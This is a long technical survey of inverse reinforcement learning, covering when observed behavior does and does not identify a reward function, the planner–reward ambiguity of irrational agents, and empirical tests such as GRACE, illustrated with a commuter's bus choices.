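Redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes while keeping their average the same. Suppose boarding a bus leads to a seat half the time and to standing the other half. A reward of 0 for both outcomes has the same average as +100 for a seat and −100 for standing, so behavior cannot distinguish them. If the chance of a seat rises to 60%, the first average stays at 0 and the second becomes 20. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a new environment changes an action's outcome probabilities, even slightly, then for any average you choose, some reward that fits the old behavior perfectly will give the action that average in the new environment. The proof needs rewards that can depend on an action's outcome. A programming language that cannot refer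 to outcomes would avoid redistribution, though not potential shaping.

Fragments are informative because they separate means from ends. Someone could ask the woman whether she would rather ride to the interchange and stop there or walk to the park. Under R she picks the park 95% of the time, and under R′ she picks the interchange 82% of the time. However, the theorem assumes that she judges a fragment only by the reward inside it. If she thinks of the beach when she hears "interchange", her answer will also reflect the reward she expects later.

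Noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones only because, under softmax, a judge's error rate shows how strong a preference is.

This ambiguity matters little if the reward will only be used where it was learned. Skalse and colleagues find that most of these sources determine the reward well enough to compute an optimal policy in the same environment. The main exception is noise-free comparisons, which show only an ordering and so cannot determine choices between gambles. Rawat and Rust describe the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, a model with 360 million parameters that Google fitted to 110 million Maps trips. It improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Because the model recommends routes on much the same roads it was fitted to, it can work without distinguishing whether people like an interchange or just pass through it.

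Economists often need more than that. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little for past data to show directly what a lower one would do. Rawat and Rust recount how researchers inferred car owners' preferences under the high tax and used them to simulate lower ones. Some such predictions hold despite the ambiguity. If the park becomes better by 7 points and nothing else changes, R and R′ both predict that she will switch to it, since the comparison is 10 to 9 under both. Predictions become unreliable when the change affects which actions lead to which outcomes.

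### Several environments or discount factors

If the analyst had watched the woman after the second bus stopped running, her walk to the park would have refuted R′. Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this idea for two softmax choosers who are assumed to share a reward function but have different transition probabilities or discount factors. If these differ enough, either the data determine the reward up to an added constant, or no single reward fits both people. The second outcome shows that some assumption is wrong.

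A second discount factor would separate R from R′ even with both buses running. For someone with a discount factor of 0.5, the beach trip is worth 5 under R and 4.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7 under R′. The park is worth 3 under both, so the beach wins 88% of the time under R and 98% under R′. But it would be hard to find two people who differ only in patience. Changes in the environment are easier to find. The London Underground strike put commuters into a second environment, but many of them also learned about better routes from it, and the theorem assumes that people already know where their actions lead.

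If the reward per step stays the same over time, the way a person's choices change as a known deadline approaches can also identify that reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues show that this works if every state is reachable and the available actions have varied enough effects.

The less accurate the data, the more the two environments must differ. The proof solves a system of linear equations, and when the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated choice frequencies become large errors in the reward. Two similar commutes may therefore meet the theorem's conditions but be too alike to be useful in practice.

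Amin and Singh let the experimenter choose the environments. They first set aside differences of units. For an optimal agent, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) produce the same behavior in every environment, so no experiment needs to separate them. Their procedure then works in two stages:

1. The experimenter gives the agent a direct choice between pairs of states. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar search finds the worst.
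2. For every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. The experimenter adjusts the odds of each gamble until the agent is about indifferent, and those odds give the state's value on a scale from 0 to 1.

Each environment can test many states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough. Nobody can rearrange a person's world this freely, so Amin and Singh also tested an experimenter who could only add walls to a 10-by-10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. An algorithm picked each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. After 25 mazes, its largest error on any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the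 better of two methods that picked mazes at random. After a single maze, the best method's error was above 5. The agent was simulated and always acted optimally, so the experiment measured how much varied environments can help when the choice rule is exactly right.

### Wrong choice rules and wrong discounting

Some mistakes in the choice rule do no harm. If an analyst assumes twice the true β, every recovered reward is half as large, which only changes the units. But Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a slightly wrong discount factor, or slightly wrong transition probabilities, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

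The beach trip shows how this can happen. Suppose the woman's discount factor is 0.9 and the analyst assumes 0.89. Her choices show that the beach trip is worth 9. A reward of 10.11 for the beach fits, since 0.89 × 10.11 is about 9. Shaping this reward with a potential of 1,000 at the interchange gives +890 for reaching the interchange and −989.89 for going on to the beach. The trip is still worth about 9 at the assumed discount factor, but it is worth −0.9 at her true one, so she would choose the park under this reward. A closer guess requires a larger potential to cause this reversal, but the data don't limit the potential's size.

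Errors remain even without such extreme potentials. If a person discounts by 0.99 per step and an analyst assumes 0.95, a reward that arrives 50 steps later will look 7.9 times as large as it is. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) that used a range of choice rules from psychology. Wrong rules also led to large errors in those experiments, but the errors shrank as the rules improved.

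Standard methods also assume that people discount exponentially, by the same factor at every step. Behavioral studies suggest that hyperbolic discounting, where a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt), describes people better. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone who can buy a gym membership (−1), then exercise (−16), and then enjoy the benefits (+30). Going home at any point pays 0. With k = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile at the start:

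−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

Once the membership is paid for, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. Someone who does not foresee this change of mind buys the membership and never uses it. An analyst who assumes exponential discounting and optimal choices can explain this only by concluding that the purchase itself costs nothing or is pleasant.

Skalse and Abate prove that, even when the analyst uses the right discount function, the behavior of people who discount in any non-exponential way generally does not reveal enough about the reward to determine which policy is optimal for it. With exponential discounting, the remaining ambiguity does not affect which policy is optimal in the original environment. Biases that the analyst does not know about make the inference harder still.

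### Distances that ignore harmless differences

Judging whether an inferred reward is nearly right requires a measure of the distance between reward functions. Comparing them number by number is misleading. R and R′ differ by 4.5 on one step and by 5 on another, so the straight-line distance between them is 6.7. Raising the park's reward in R from 3 to 9.5 gives a function only 6.5 away from R, yet the woman now prefers the park.

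Better measures first remove the differences that cannot affect behavior. The STARC metrics, used in Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper, replace each reward function with a standard member of its equivalent set, rescale the result to a fixed size, and measure the distance between the rescaled versions. One way to get a standard member is to score each step by how much it raises or lowers the expected total under some fixed policy, such as tossing a coin at home. Under both R and R′, the first bus then scores +3, the walk to the park −3 and the second bus 0, so the distance between R and R′ is zero. With the improved park, the first bus scores −0.25 and the park +0.25. After rescaling, these scores are the exact opposite of R's, so the distance from R is as large as it can be.

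Regret is the reward lost by optimizing the inferred reward instead of the true one. Skalse and Abate show that a STARC distance gives both upper and lower bounds on the worst possible regret, so a small distance guarantees small losses and a large one means that large losses are possible. EPIC, an older measure, gives only an upper bound. Another measure, DARD, accounts for the environment's transitions but was introduced without a proven bound.

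The guarantee holds only for the environment used to compute the distance. R and R′ are at distance zero, but they are no longer equivalent once the second bus stops running. A recovered reward can therefore score perfectly on such a measure and still encode the wrong goal. Tests of recovered programs should also change the environment. The same caution applies when designers add shaping terms to the true reward to speed up training.

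### What a preference for short programs adds

A search for short programs picks one reward function from the equivalent set, often a sensible one. It would rule out the reward with +890 and −989.89, because those numbers take many digits. It would also choose R, which has two non-zero rewards, over R′, which has three. R is correct if the woman rides the bus only to get to the beach. But if she likes the bookshop at the interchange and R′ is the truth, her behavior is exactly the same, so the search still returns R.

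Sometimes program length cannot distinguish the goal from a step on the way to it. Shaping with a potential of 10 at the interchange moves the whole value of the beach trip to the first bus ride, so the reward becomes 9 for reaching the interchange, 3 for the park and 0 for the beach. "Interchange 9, park 3" is as short as "beach 10, park 3" and fits the behavior equally well.

Variety in the data can break the tie between a program that rewards a destination and one that rewards the stops along the way. If a person takes three bus lines to the beach, each through a different interchange, a program that rewards the interchanges needs three clauses, while one that rewards the beach needs only one. A preference for short programs therefore tends to find goals when people reach them by many routes, but it can mistake a habit for a goal when they always take the same route. Even varied routes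 don't prove that the beach is the goal, since the person could like all three interchanges.

Economists face the same choice and resolve it with a constraint they call a normalization. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes how adding such a constraint singles out one member of the equivalent set. A common constraint fixes the reward of one action in each state, for example by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", because if it is wrong, the recovered rewards are wrong even though the model fits perfectly. Choosing the shortest program is the same kind of assumption, and a better fit cannot confirm it either.

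Choosing the simplest reward that fits the behavior can work very well if the true reward is simple. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies rewards that change over time, as when an agent explores, gets thirsty and then wants to go home. Of all the rewards that fit, its algorithm finds one that changes as few times as possible. The algorithm was tested on simulated agents that acted for 50 steps on a 5-by-5 grid and whose rewards changed five times. Given an agent's exact policy, it found all five changes in each of ten trials.

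With estimated policies, the algorithm found an average of 1.1 changes from 200,000 recorded runs and 3.5 from a million. It needed 8 million to find all five every time. It never reported too many changes, and it missed some with less data partly because its strict 99.99% confidence level lets it accept any simple reward that the data have not firmly excluded. Description length is also biased toward simple answers when data are scarce.

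Shehab and colleagues also tested whether simple rewards carry over to new environments. This time the true reward was a changing mixture of two features, being at home and being at the water, and the method looked for a reward built from as few features as possible. When they then blocked some paths in the grid or made some squares hard to leave, the recovered reward predicted the agent's new behavior almost as well as the true reward did, and better than two earlier methods. But the method started from the exact policy, and the true reward had the simple structure it was looking for. The experiment does not show what happens when a person's values lack that structure.

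Another option is to keep the whole set of candidates. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits and then treat it as true. They suggest choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss across all the candidates. Suppose someone has to plan the woman's day after the second bus stops running, and R and R′ are the only candidates. Sending her to the park loses at most 1.5, if R′ is true, and sending her to the interchange loses up to 3, if R is true, so the park is safer. If "interchange 9, park 3" is also a candidate, the park could lose 6, and the interchange becomes safer. Because the safer choice can depend on which candidates are included, a search should report the other short programs that fit equally well along with the shortest one.

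## Telling values apart from mistakes

The results so far assume that the choice rule is known or nearly right. For real people, an analyst has to infer that rule too, often from the same choices that are supposed to reveal the person's values.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano isolated this difficulty in 2015 with what he called the easy goal inference problem. An analyst with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations has to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considered even this version wide open. A perfect model of behavior only lets a machine imitate the person. To do better than she does, the machine also needs an error model, which specifies which of her choices to treat as mistakes, so Christiano calls the error model "the main affair". He thinks a simple error model is about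 right for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people act roughly rationally, but he does not expect one to work for designing a city or running a company.

### Many pairs for one behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this worry into a mathematical argument. They write a person's policy π as a planner p applied to a reward function R:

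p(R) = π

A planner p takes any reward function R and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a person if p returns her policy when given R. The analyst already knows her whole policy, so watching her for longer cannot help.

Suppose the commuter values her time at 25 cents a minute but uses the 20-minute program as a shortcut in the mornings, looking at only the money or only the time. When she picks (2,45) over (3,30), she makes a mistake that costs her the equivalent of $2.75. Most people would accept this as a sensible account of her, so we can call it the intended pair. The table lists it first, followed by four other pairs that produce the same behavior. Under all five, she takes (2,45) and (2,40). The last two columns show what a machine would book for her if it optimized each row's reward.

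| Planner | Reward | (2,45) or (3,30)? | (2,40) or (6,30)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shortcut | −dollars − 0.25 × minutes | (3,30) | (2,40) |
| A perfect optimizer | 1 for the trip she takes, 0 for the other | (2,45) | (2,40) |
| A perfect minimizer | −1 for the trip she takes, 0 for the other | (3,30) | (6,30) |
| A fixed routine that ignores the reward | 0 for every trip | Either | Either |
| The shortcut with the reward's sign reversed | dollars + 0.25 × minutes | (2,45) | (6,30) |

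Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle pairs degenerate. The perfect optimizer can reproduce even the commuter's circular choices, because its reward depends on which two trips are on offer and not just on the trip. The fixed routine returns her policy whatever reward it is given, so behavior alone cannot rule out any reward.

Acting cautiously does not protect the machine from this ignorance, because whatever it does, some compatible reward makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. Suppose the best and worst policies under a compatible reward differ by D in expected return. If the machine's policy scores in the lower half of that range, the machine loses at least D/2. If it scores in the upper half, the machine loses at least D/2 when the reward's sign is reversed, since the worst policy then becomes the best.

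### What a preference for simplicity changes

An obvious remedy is to choose the shortest compatible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure length by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. They argue that this remedy fails, in five steps:

1. Every compatible pair yields the behavior, by running the planner on the reward. So the behavior takes at most a few more bits to write down than any compatible pair.
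2. A few extra instructions turn a program for the behavior into any of the degenerate pairs. For example, the reward "1 for the trip she takes" just runs the behavior program and compares its answer with the trip.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a few instructions of the shortest compatible pair.
4. Two minus signs turn the intended pair into its opposite, so length barely separates these two either.
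5. The intended pair is much longer than the shortest one, because it has to record which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are.

They prove the first four steps, given a suitable programming language. The fifth is a conjecture, and some of their evidence for it comes from anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a judgment. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would need to include the size of every such effect. Judgments about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, between people, and even with the order of the questions. After centuries of trying, nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring values from behavior.

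The choice of programming language affects the length of every program. Translating between two general-purpose languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be arbitrarily large. A language could use the single character 0 for the commuter's intended pair and require thousands of bits for every other pair. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that wrapping a behavior, applying a planner and reversing signs add no more than c bits, for some c that seems intuitively small. Ordinary programming languages should easily meet this condition, but a language built around the intended pair would not. Its designer would also need to know that pair already. Milder versions are common. For example, a language with ready-made commands for loss aversion and forgetting shortens every pair that uses them, and so builds in a view of which biases people have.

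Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If running time counts as well as length, the fixed routine does no worse, since it runs about as fast as the behavior itself. Limiting only the planner's length still allows the perfect optimizer, and limiting only the reward's length still allows the reward of zero. Requiring the two to be about equally long excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it can still allow a hybrid that uses the fixed routine in half of all situations and the made-to-order reward in the other half.

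### How far the argument reaches

The first three steps show that the degenerate pairs are nearly as short as the intended pair, but not that they are nearly as probable. Suppose the shortest program for the commuter's behavior takes 1,000 bits and works by running the shortcut on the money-and-time reward. Each degenerate pair then contains that whole program plus a wrapper of, say, 20 bits. Under a prior that halves a program's probability with each extra bit, the intended pair is about a million times as probable as any of them.

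The case against simplicity as a guide therefore depends on the fifth step, that the behavior has a shorter description that bypasses the intended pair. Much of the evidence shows only that the intended pair is long to describe, which doesn't establish this step because a person's behavior is long to describe too. A better argument is that the intended pair includes distinctions that behavior alone doesn't settle. For example, it classes paying extra for a favorite chocolate as a preference and paying extra after seeing a high number as a bias. Such distinctions take extra bits unless they follow from the behavior in some simple way, and nobody has found one. The conjecture is unproven but plausible for real people, since the shortest program for a brain's output need not have separate parts for values and planning.

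The sign reversal in the fourth step is a problem even for tiny programs. As a tree, "dollars + 0.25 × minutes" has five nodes and "−dollars − 0.25 × minutes" has six. If the commuter took the best trip every time, and the language had equally short commands for "maximize" and "minimize", the shortest pair would be a minimizer with a reward that rises with cost and delay. A machine that maximized this reward would book her the slowest and most expensive trips. Banning minimizers solves this, but the reason for the ban is that people usually try to get what they want, not that minimizers need longer programs.

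Most program searches use a restricted language with a fixed family of planners, and the proof does not apply to them. Its second step requires a planner or a reward that can contain an arbitrary program for the behavior. Suppose the only planners are softmax with a positive β and the shortcut with an adjustable time limit, and rewards are sums of terms in dollars and minutes. This language has no fixed routine or minimizer, and its rewards cannot refer to "the trip she takes". Description length can then select the intended pair, if the language includes it.

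Some ambiguity can survive even in a small language, as with the commuter's 45-minute nursery deadline. One planner-reward pair puts the limit in the reward, as a large penalty for arriving late. Another puts it in the planner, as a habit of not considering long trips, and its reward is minus the price in dollars. The two pairs are about equally long and predict the same choices by the commuter. But given a choice between a $1 trip that takes 50 minutes and a $4 trip that takes 30, a machine that maximizes the first reward books the $4 trip, while one that maximizes the second books the $1 trip.

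### Assumptions that separate the two

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learning values requires normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation cannot supply. They compare this to David Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. People routinely judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree, so they must already share such assumptions. But these assumptions are hard to write down. Excluding the three degenerate pairs by name is easy, but it leaves hybrids like the half-and-half one.

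Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually assume people choose their best option every time, and that choices look random only because the person sees things the analyst does not. Other researchers interpret the same softmax formula as describing noise in the choosing. Under the 25-cent formula, the commuter takes (3,30) with 94% probability. Economists would say that on the other 6% of mornings she had a reason to take (2,45), such as a heavy bag and a free seat, so a machine should leave her choice alone. If the randomness is noise, she made a mistake and the machine should correct her. Both interpretations give the same probabilities, so observing more choices cannot show which is right.

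*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A model that treats mistakes as random noise cannot distinguish a student who underestimated the work from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. If the analyst assumes that the student overvalues immediate rewards, the analyst would infer that the student enjoys writing all night, and a machine trying to help might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

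Shah and colleagues, citing Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, warn that a wrong model of someone's errors can lead to arbitrarily bad results. Accurate predictions do little to prevent this. Suppose a man takes a slow night bus for 49 weeks to save for a holiday in the 50th. The theory that he likes night buses correctly predicts what he does in about 98% of the weeks. A theory that identifies his goal correctly but is slightly wrong about how he plans could easily score lower, and a search that favors accurate predictions would then discard it.

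### Biases written as programs

If an analyst has a good idea of which biases to expect, the planner itself can be a short program. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) wrote planners for people with false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Each program has two functions that call each other. One chooses an action by softmax, and the other calculates the action's discounted utility by simulating what the person will do next. A "naive" planner simulates a future self who weighs rewards as the person does now, while a "sophisticated" one includes the way that weighting will change. In the code, the two planners differ only in a single number that one function passes to the other.

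Suppose a naive woman passes a donut shop on her way to a vegetarian cafe. She weights a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + d), and the donut is worth 6 to her. At the start, the donut shop is three steps away and the cafe is five. She sets off for the cafe, so its value V must satisfy V/6 > 6/4, or V > 9. Two steps later, the donut shop is one step away and the cafe is three. She gives in, so V/4 < 6/2, or V < 12. With the right planner, her lapse places the cafe's value between 9 and 12. If she had no bias, walking to the cafe would show only that it was worth more than 6. *Human irrationality* (2021) also shows that a bias can make behavior reveal more about values. In its example, a rational agent steps away from a hole whatever the rewards beyond it are, so its move reveals nothing about them, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

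Evans and colleagues compared their model's inferences with people's, using an agent that ended up at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once. The model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the cafe, while a version without the discounting bias inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people, 54% inferred a preference for the cafe, which is too close to an even split to show much. Another experiment gives better support. Its 120 participants had seen the agent visit the cafe before and knew that it had accurate information. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or took a detour to avoid it.

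When other participants lacked that background, they tended to favor different explanations, such as the agent not knowing about a closer donut shop, and the model's ranking shifted in the same direction. So even with only a few kinds of planner, one walk often fits several combinations of beliefs, biases and values. The agent was fictional, so nobody could check which explanation was right. Agreement with human judges therefore shows only that the model's assumptions about people match theirs.

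### Biases learned from tasks with known goals

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of writing it by hand. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators were optimal, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. Each came in two versions, with and without softmax noise. A neural network served as the planner, taking in a map and a reward function and returning a policy.

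One method first trained this network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then held it fixed and inferred the rewards in 1,000 other tasks. A second method, which used no known rewards, trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the demonstrations. To score each method, the researchers planned optimally for the inferred reward and measured how much of the available true reward the resulting plan earned.

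| Method | Share of true reward earned, average |
|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |
| Assume a softmax demonstrator | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn both together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn both together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row is an experimental version of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Without the optimal start, the method recovered almost nothing of value, yet it predicted behavior better than the alternatives. For optimal demonstrators on new maps, it predicted 72.4% of actions, compared with 63.6% with the start, so anyone judging the two by prediction alone would have picked the version without it.

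The researchers were cautious about the successes because they thought the loss from a neural network's approximate planning outweighed the gain from learning the biases. Their results support this for the six demonstrators without noise. An exact planner that assumed optimality earned between 87.5% and 98.9% for these demonstrators, beating the learned planner each time, even though the assumption was wrong for five of them. With noisy demonstrators, the exact planner often failed badly, which lowered its overall average to 71.9%. Learning the planner therefore helps when nobody knows what kind of errors to expect.

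With real people, researchers could use paid tasks to set known goals. They could pay the commuter to choose routes in a game with a stated price per minute, infer her planning shortcut from her errors, and correct for it in her real choices. This assumes that she plans the same way in both settings. Shah and colleagues call that a strong assumption, since people may have special habits for particular tasks.

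### Evidence beyond ordinary choices

Some mistakes come from inexperience and fade as people learn, but most methods assume a person's policy stays fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer the reward of someone who is still learning, under weaker assumptions than noisy optimality. The London commuters who found better routes after the strike revealed more about their values through their later choices than through their earlier ones.

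Other errors never fade. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated user who repeatedly picks among options that succeed or fail with unknown probabilities. Suppose a commuter's train is on time on 60% of days, but she remembers half of the late days as punctual. The train then seems punctual on 80% of days. Biechy and colleagues prove that her choices have exactly the same probabilities as those of an accurate observer whose train is on time on 80% of days. Classifiers trained on sequences of up to 800 choices did no better than chance at telling such users apart. Facts about the world can distinguish them, since the railway's records would show how often each commuter's train was on time.

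Confirmation bias is easier to expose because the surer someone is that an option is good, the more of its failures she explains away. Biechy and colleagues tested this by making one option fail repeatedly. Unbiased users soon gave it up, while biased ones kept choosing it. After 16 forced failures, the best guess about whether a user was biased would be right about 95% of the time. A gentler version that left users free to choose took 27 rounds. But the test cannot detect a fixed bias under which failures always register as failures, such as remembering some punctual days as late. It is still unknown which interventions would expose fixed biases that turn some failures into successes, like the faulty memory for late trains, or whether observation alone could reveal confirmation bias. Biechy and colleagues say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users, and that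 nobody should fabricate outcomes.

A milder intervention is to direct someone's attention. People who ignore a feature may not care about it, or may not have noticed it. The method in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) collects some demonstrations, points out the neglected features, and then collects more. It assumes the person's reward stays the same but lets their reliability on each feature differ between the two rounds. If the commuter switches to (3,30) once somebody points out the 15 minutes, her earlier choice was probably due to inattention. This assumes that the reminder changed only what she noticed, not what she wanted.

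*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts the rationality parameter β for individual ratings of chatbot answers. Lowering β for every rating of a question that tends to trigger a bias would also discount ratings from people who avoided the bias. Any such adjustment requires a criterion for deciding which ratings look biased, and that criterion is another normative assumption.

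The most direct evidence would be the algorithm a person used to make a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's confident bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, and the call is rational under both. Her algorithm would show which reward she has. If she wants the money, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above half. If she wants to lose, it estimates that chance from Bob's manner and calls if it is below half. This test works only if the variable labeled as her chance of winning really represents it. A program recovered from her choices alone cannot supply this evidence, because the search picked its parts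 and their labels to fit those choices.

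## Tests in which the true goal is known

A program can fit someone's behavior and still encode the wrong goal. To measure how often this happens, researchers need cases where the goal is known because an experimenter set it or a participant wrote it down. Most experiments train a new agent on the recovered program and count how often the agent achieves the true goal. They do this rather than compare the program with the true goal line by line because two programs that look different can reward the same behavior.

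### Reward code from demonstrations

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, tested a system from Apple that turns demonstrations into a reward function written in Python. It works in five steps:

1. A language model reads some of the expert demonstrations and writes a first set of reward functions. It can also mark the states that complete the task. All other states then count as negative examples, along with everything a random agent does.
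2. Each function gets a fitness score for how well it separates expert states from negative ones.
3. GRACE picks some of the fitter functions and shows the language model their code, a sample of states they scored badly, and the scores they gave. The model rewrites the code to fix these failures, and the best functions, old and new, survive to the next round.
4. GRACE trains an agent on the best function for a limited time and adds the agent's behavior to the negative examples. The search then starts again with the larger set.
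5. If a function separates the examples well but agents learn poorly from it, GRACE shows the language model whole demonstrations with the reward at each step. It then asks for a reward that rises steadily along them.

The fitness of a reward function r is

f(r) = average of log D(s) over expert states + average of log(1 − D(s)) over negative states

where D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a|s)), and π(a|s) is the agent's probability of taking action a in state s. Suppose that probability is always 0.25. A function that gives expert states +2 and negative states −2 has a fitness of −0.47, while one that gives every state 0 has a fitness of −1.83.

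This formula comes from AIRL, a neural method from 2018. As Zhou and Li note, a network that can score any action in any state maximizes the formula by returning the log of the expert's policy. This is the reward in Rawat and Rust's cautionary example, which gives the driver credit for the left turn itself. GRACE's functions score states rather than actions, so they generally cannot return this solution.

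### How GRACE compares with neural methods

The main comparison is with GAIL, a neural method from 2016. GAIL trains a network to distinguish the expert's behavior from the agent's, and rewards the agent for behavior that the network classifies as the expert's. AIRL changes this method so that the network's score can be used as a reward in other environments.

BabyAI is a collection of small grid worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball". The demonstrations came from a bot that solves the levels optimally. GRACE used 8 demonstrations per task. GAIL used 2,000 because its success rate with only 8 was near zero on most tasks. The table gives success rates for agents trained on each reward. Sapora and colleagues designed the last three tasks so that the language model could not have seen them in its training data.

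| Task | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks under one reward function | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| OpenTwoDoors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| OpenDoorLoc | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| OpenMatchingDoor (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| PlaceBetween (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| SortColors (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GRACE beat GAIL on 16 of the 20 individual tasks and tied on the other 4. Part of this advantage may come from the input. GRACE's programs read a grid of codes for each square's object and color, while GAIL's network took images. The programs could also read the instruction, so GRACE had to infer only what counts as going to the red ball, not that the red ball was the target.

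Success rates also depend on both whether a reward is correct and whether it is easy to learn from. On OpenDoorLoc, agents did far better with GRACE's reward than with the true one. The true reward is given only for success, so an agent that never succeeds by chance learns nothing, while GRACE's programs can reward partial progress. On PlaceBetween and SortColors, agents failed even with the true reward, so these tasks cannot show whether GRACE found the goal. Of the three new tasks, that leaves OpenMatchingDoor, where the agent has to find a key, note its color and open the door of that color. GRACE's reward led to success less than half as often as the true one. One task is weak evidence, but it is the best available here on goals that the language model could not have memorized, and it is much less favorable to GRACE than the multi-task result.

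MuJoCo is a physics simulator in which the agent moves a jointed body. These are average returns under the true reward, over five runs:

| Body | True reward | GAIL, 10 demonstrations | GAIL, 200 | AIRL, 200 | GRACE with GPT-4o | GRACE with Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 1,902 | 2,056 | 2,028 | 2,143 | 2,106 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 790 | 1,982 | 2,108 | 2,072 | 2,229 |
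| Ant | 6,239 | 3,871 | 5,521 | 4,308 | 5,707 | 6,085 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 4,772 | 6,521 | 6,512 | 5,809 | 5,921 |

GRACE is competitive with the neural methods on the first three bodies, though its Walker results vary too much between runs (standard deviations of about 600) to show which method is better. On Humanoid, both neural methods clearly outperform GRACE once they have 200 demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model could not interpret the long lists of numbers that describe the humanoid's body. Both language models are much weaker than those of late 2026, so the gap may have narrowed since. The search also requires many calls to the language model, about 2,000 per task.

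The MuJoCo programs are hard to read as statements of a goal. The published program for Hopper, a one-legged robot, adds up bonuses and penalties for numbered features such as "feature 5", with no indication of what they measure. It reads like a list of differences between the expert's states and the learner's, which is roughly what it is, since the language model wrote it from statistics on those differences.

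Some of the program's comments are also wrong. One describes a "strong bonus" for negative values of feature 0, but the code adds 2 × min(0, x), which lowers the reward when x is negative, and a later line subtracts another half point per unit. A value of −1 lowers the reward by 2.5 points and a value of +1 lowers it by 2, so the program slightly favors positive values, which it is supposed to discourage. A reader who trusted the comments would get the sign wrong. The program still trains a good hopper, so its high return would not reveal the error.

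### What a perfect fitness score means

GRACE reportedly reached a fitness of 1.0 on every BabyAI task and on its Android tasks. The formula above can never exceed zero, so this figure must be on another scale. Sapora and colleagues explain that 1.0 means every expert state scores higher than every negative state. The result therefore depends heavily on which negative states the search has used.

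Suppose every demonstration ends with the agent facing a red ball, and the random agent always ends facing a wall or an empty square. "Face the red ball", "face any ball" and "face any object" all get a perfect score. Ruling out the last two would take a near miss, such as a run that ends facing a blue ball, and a random agent produces few of these. In BabyAI, a single negative run was enough for 95% accuracy when there were plenty of demonstrations, which suggests that the contrast was easy. The held-out test data came from the same bot and the same kind of random agent, so a perfect test score shows that the program works in new layouts, but not that it would reject near misses.

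The Android tasks have the same weakness. In the demonstrations, people used the Clock app, for example to set a timer, and the negative examples came from other apps, such as Calculator and Calendar. A function that checked only whether the Clock app was open would rank every demonstration above every negative example, unless the language model had also marked the earlier clock screens as negative.

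The published timer program does much better than that. It gives 0.2 points for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 more for correct leading digits, and 100 once the digits match the request, even if the timer is not running. Anyone who wants the timer started can find that last condition in the code and change it, which is an advantage over a neural network.

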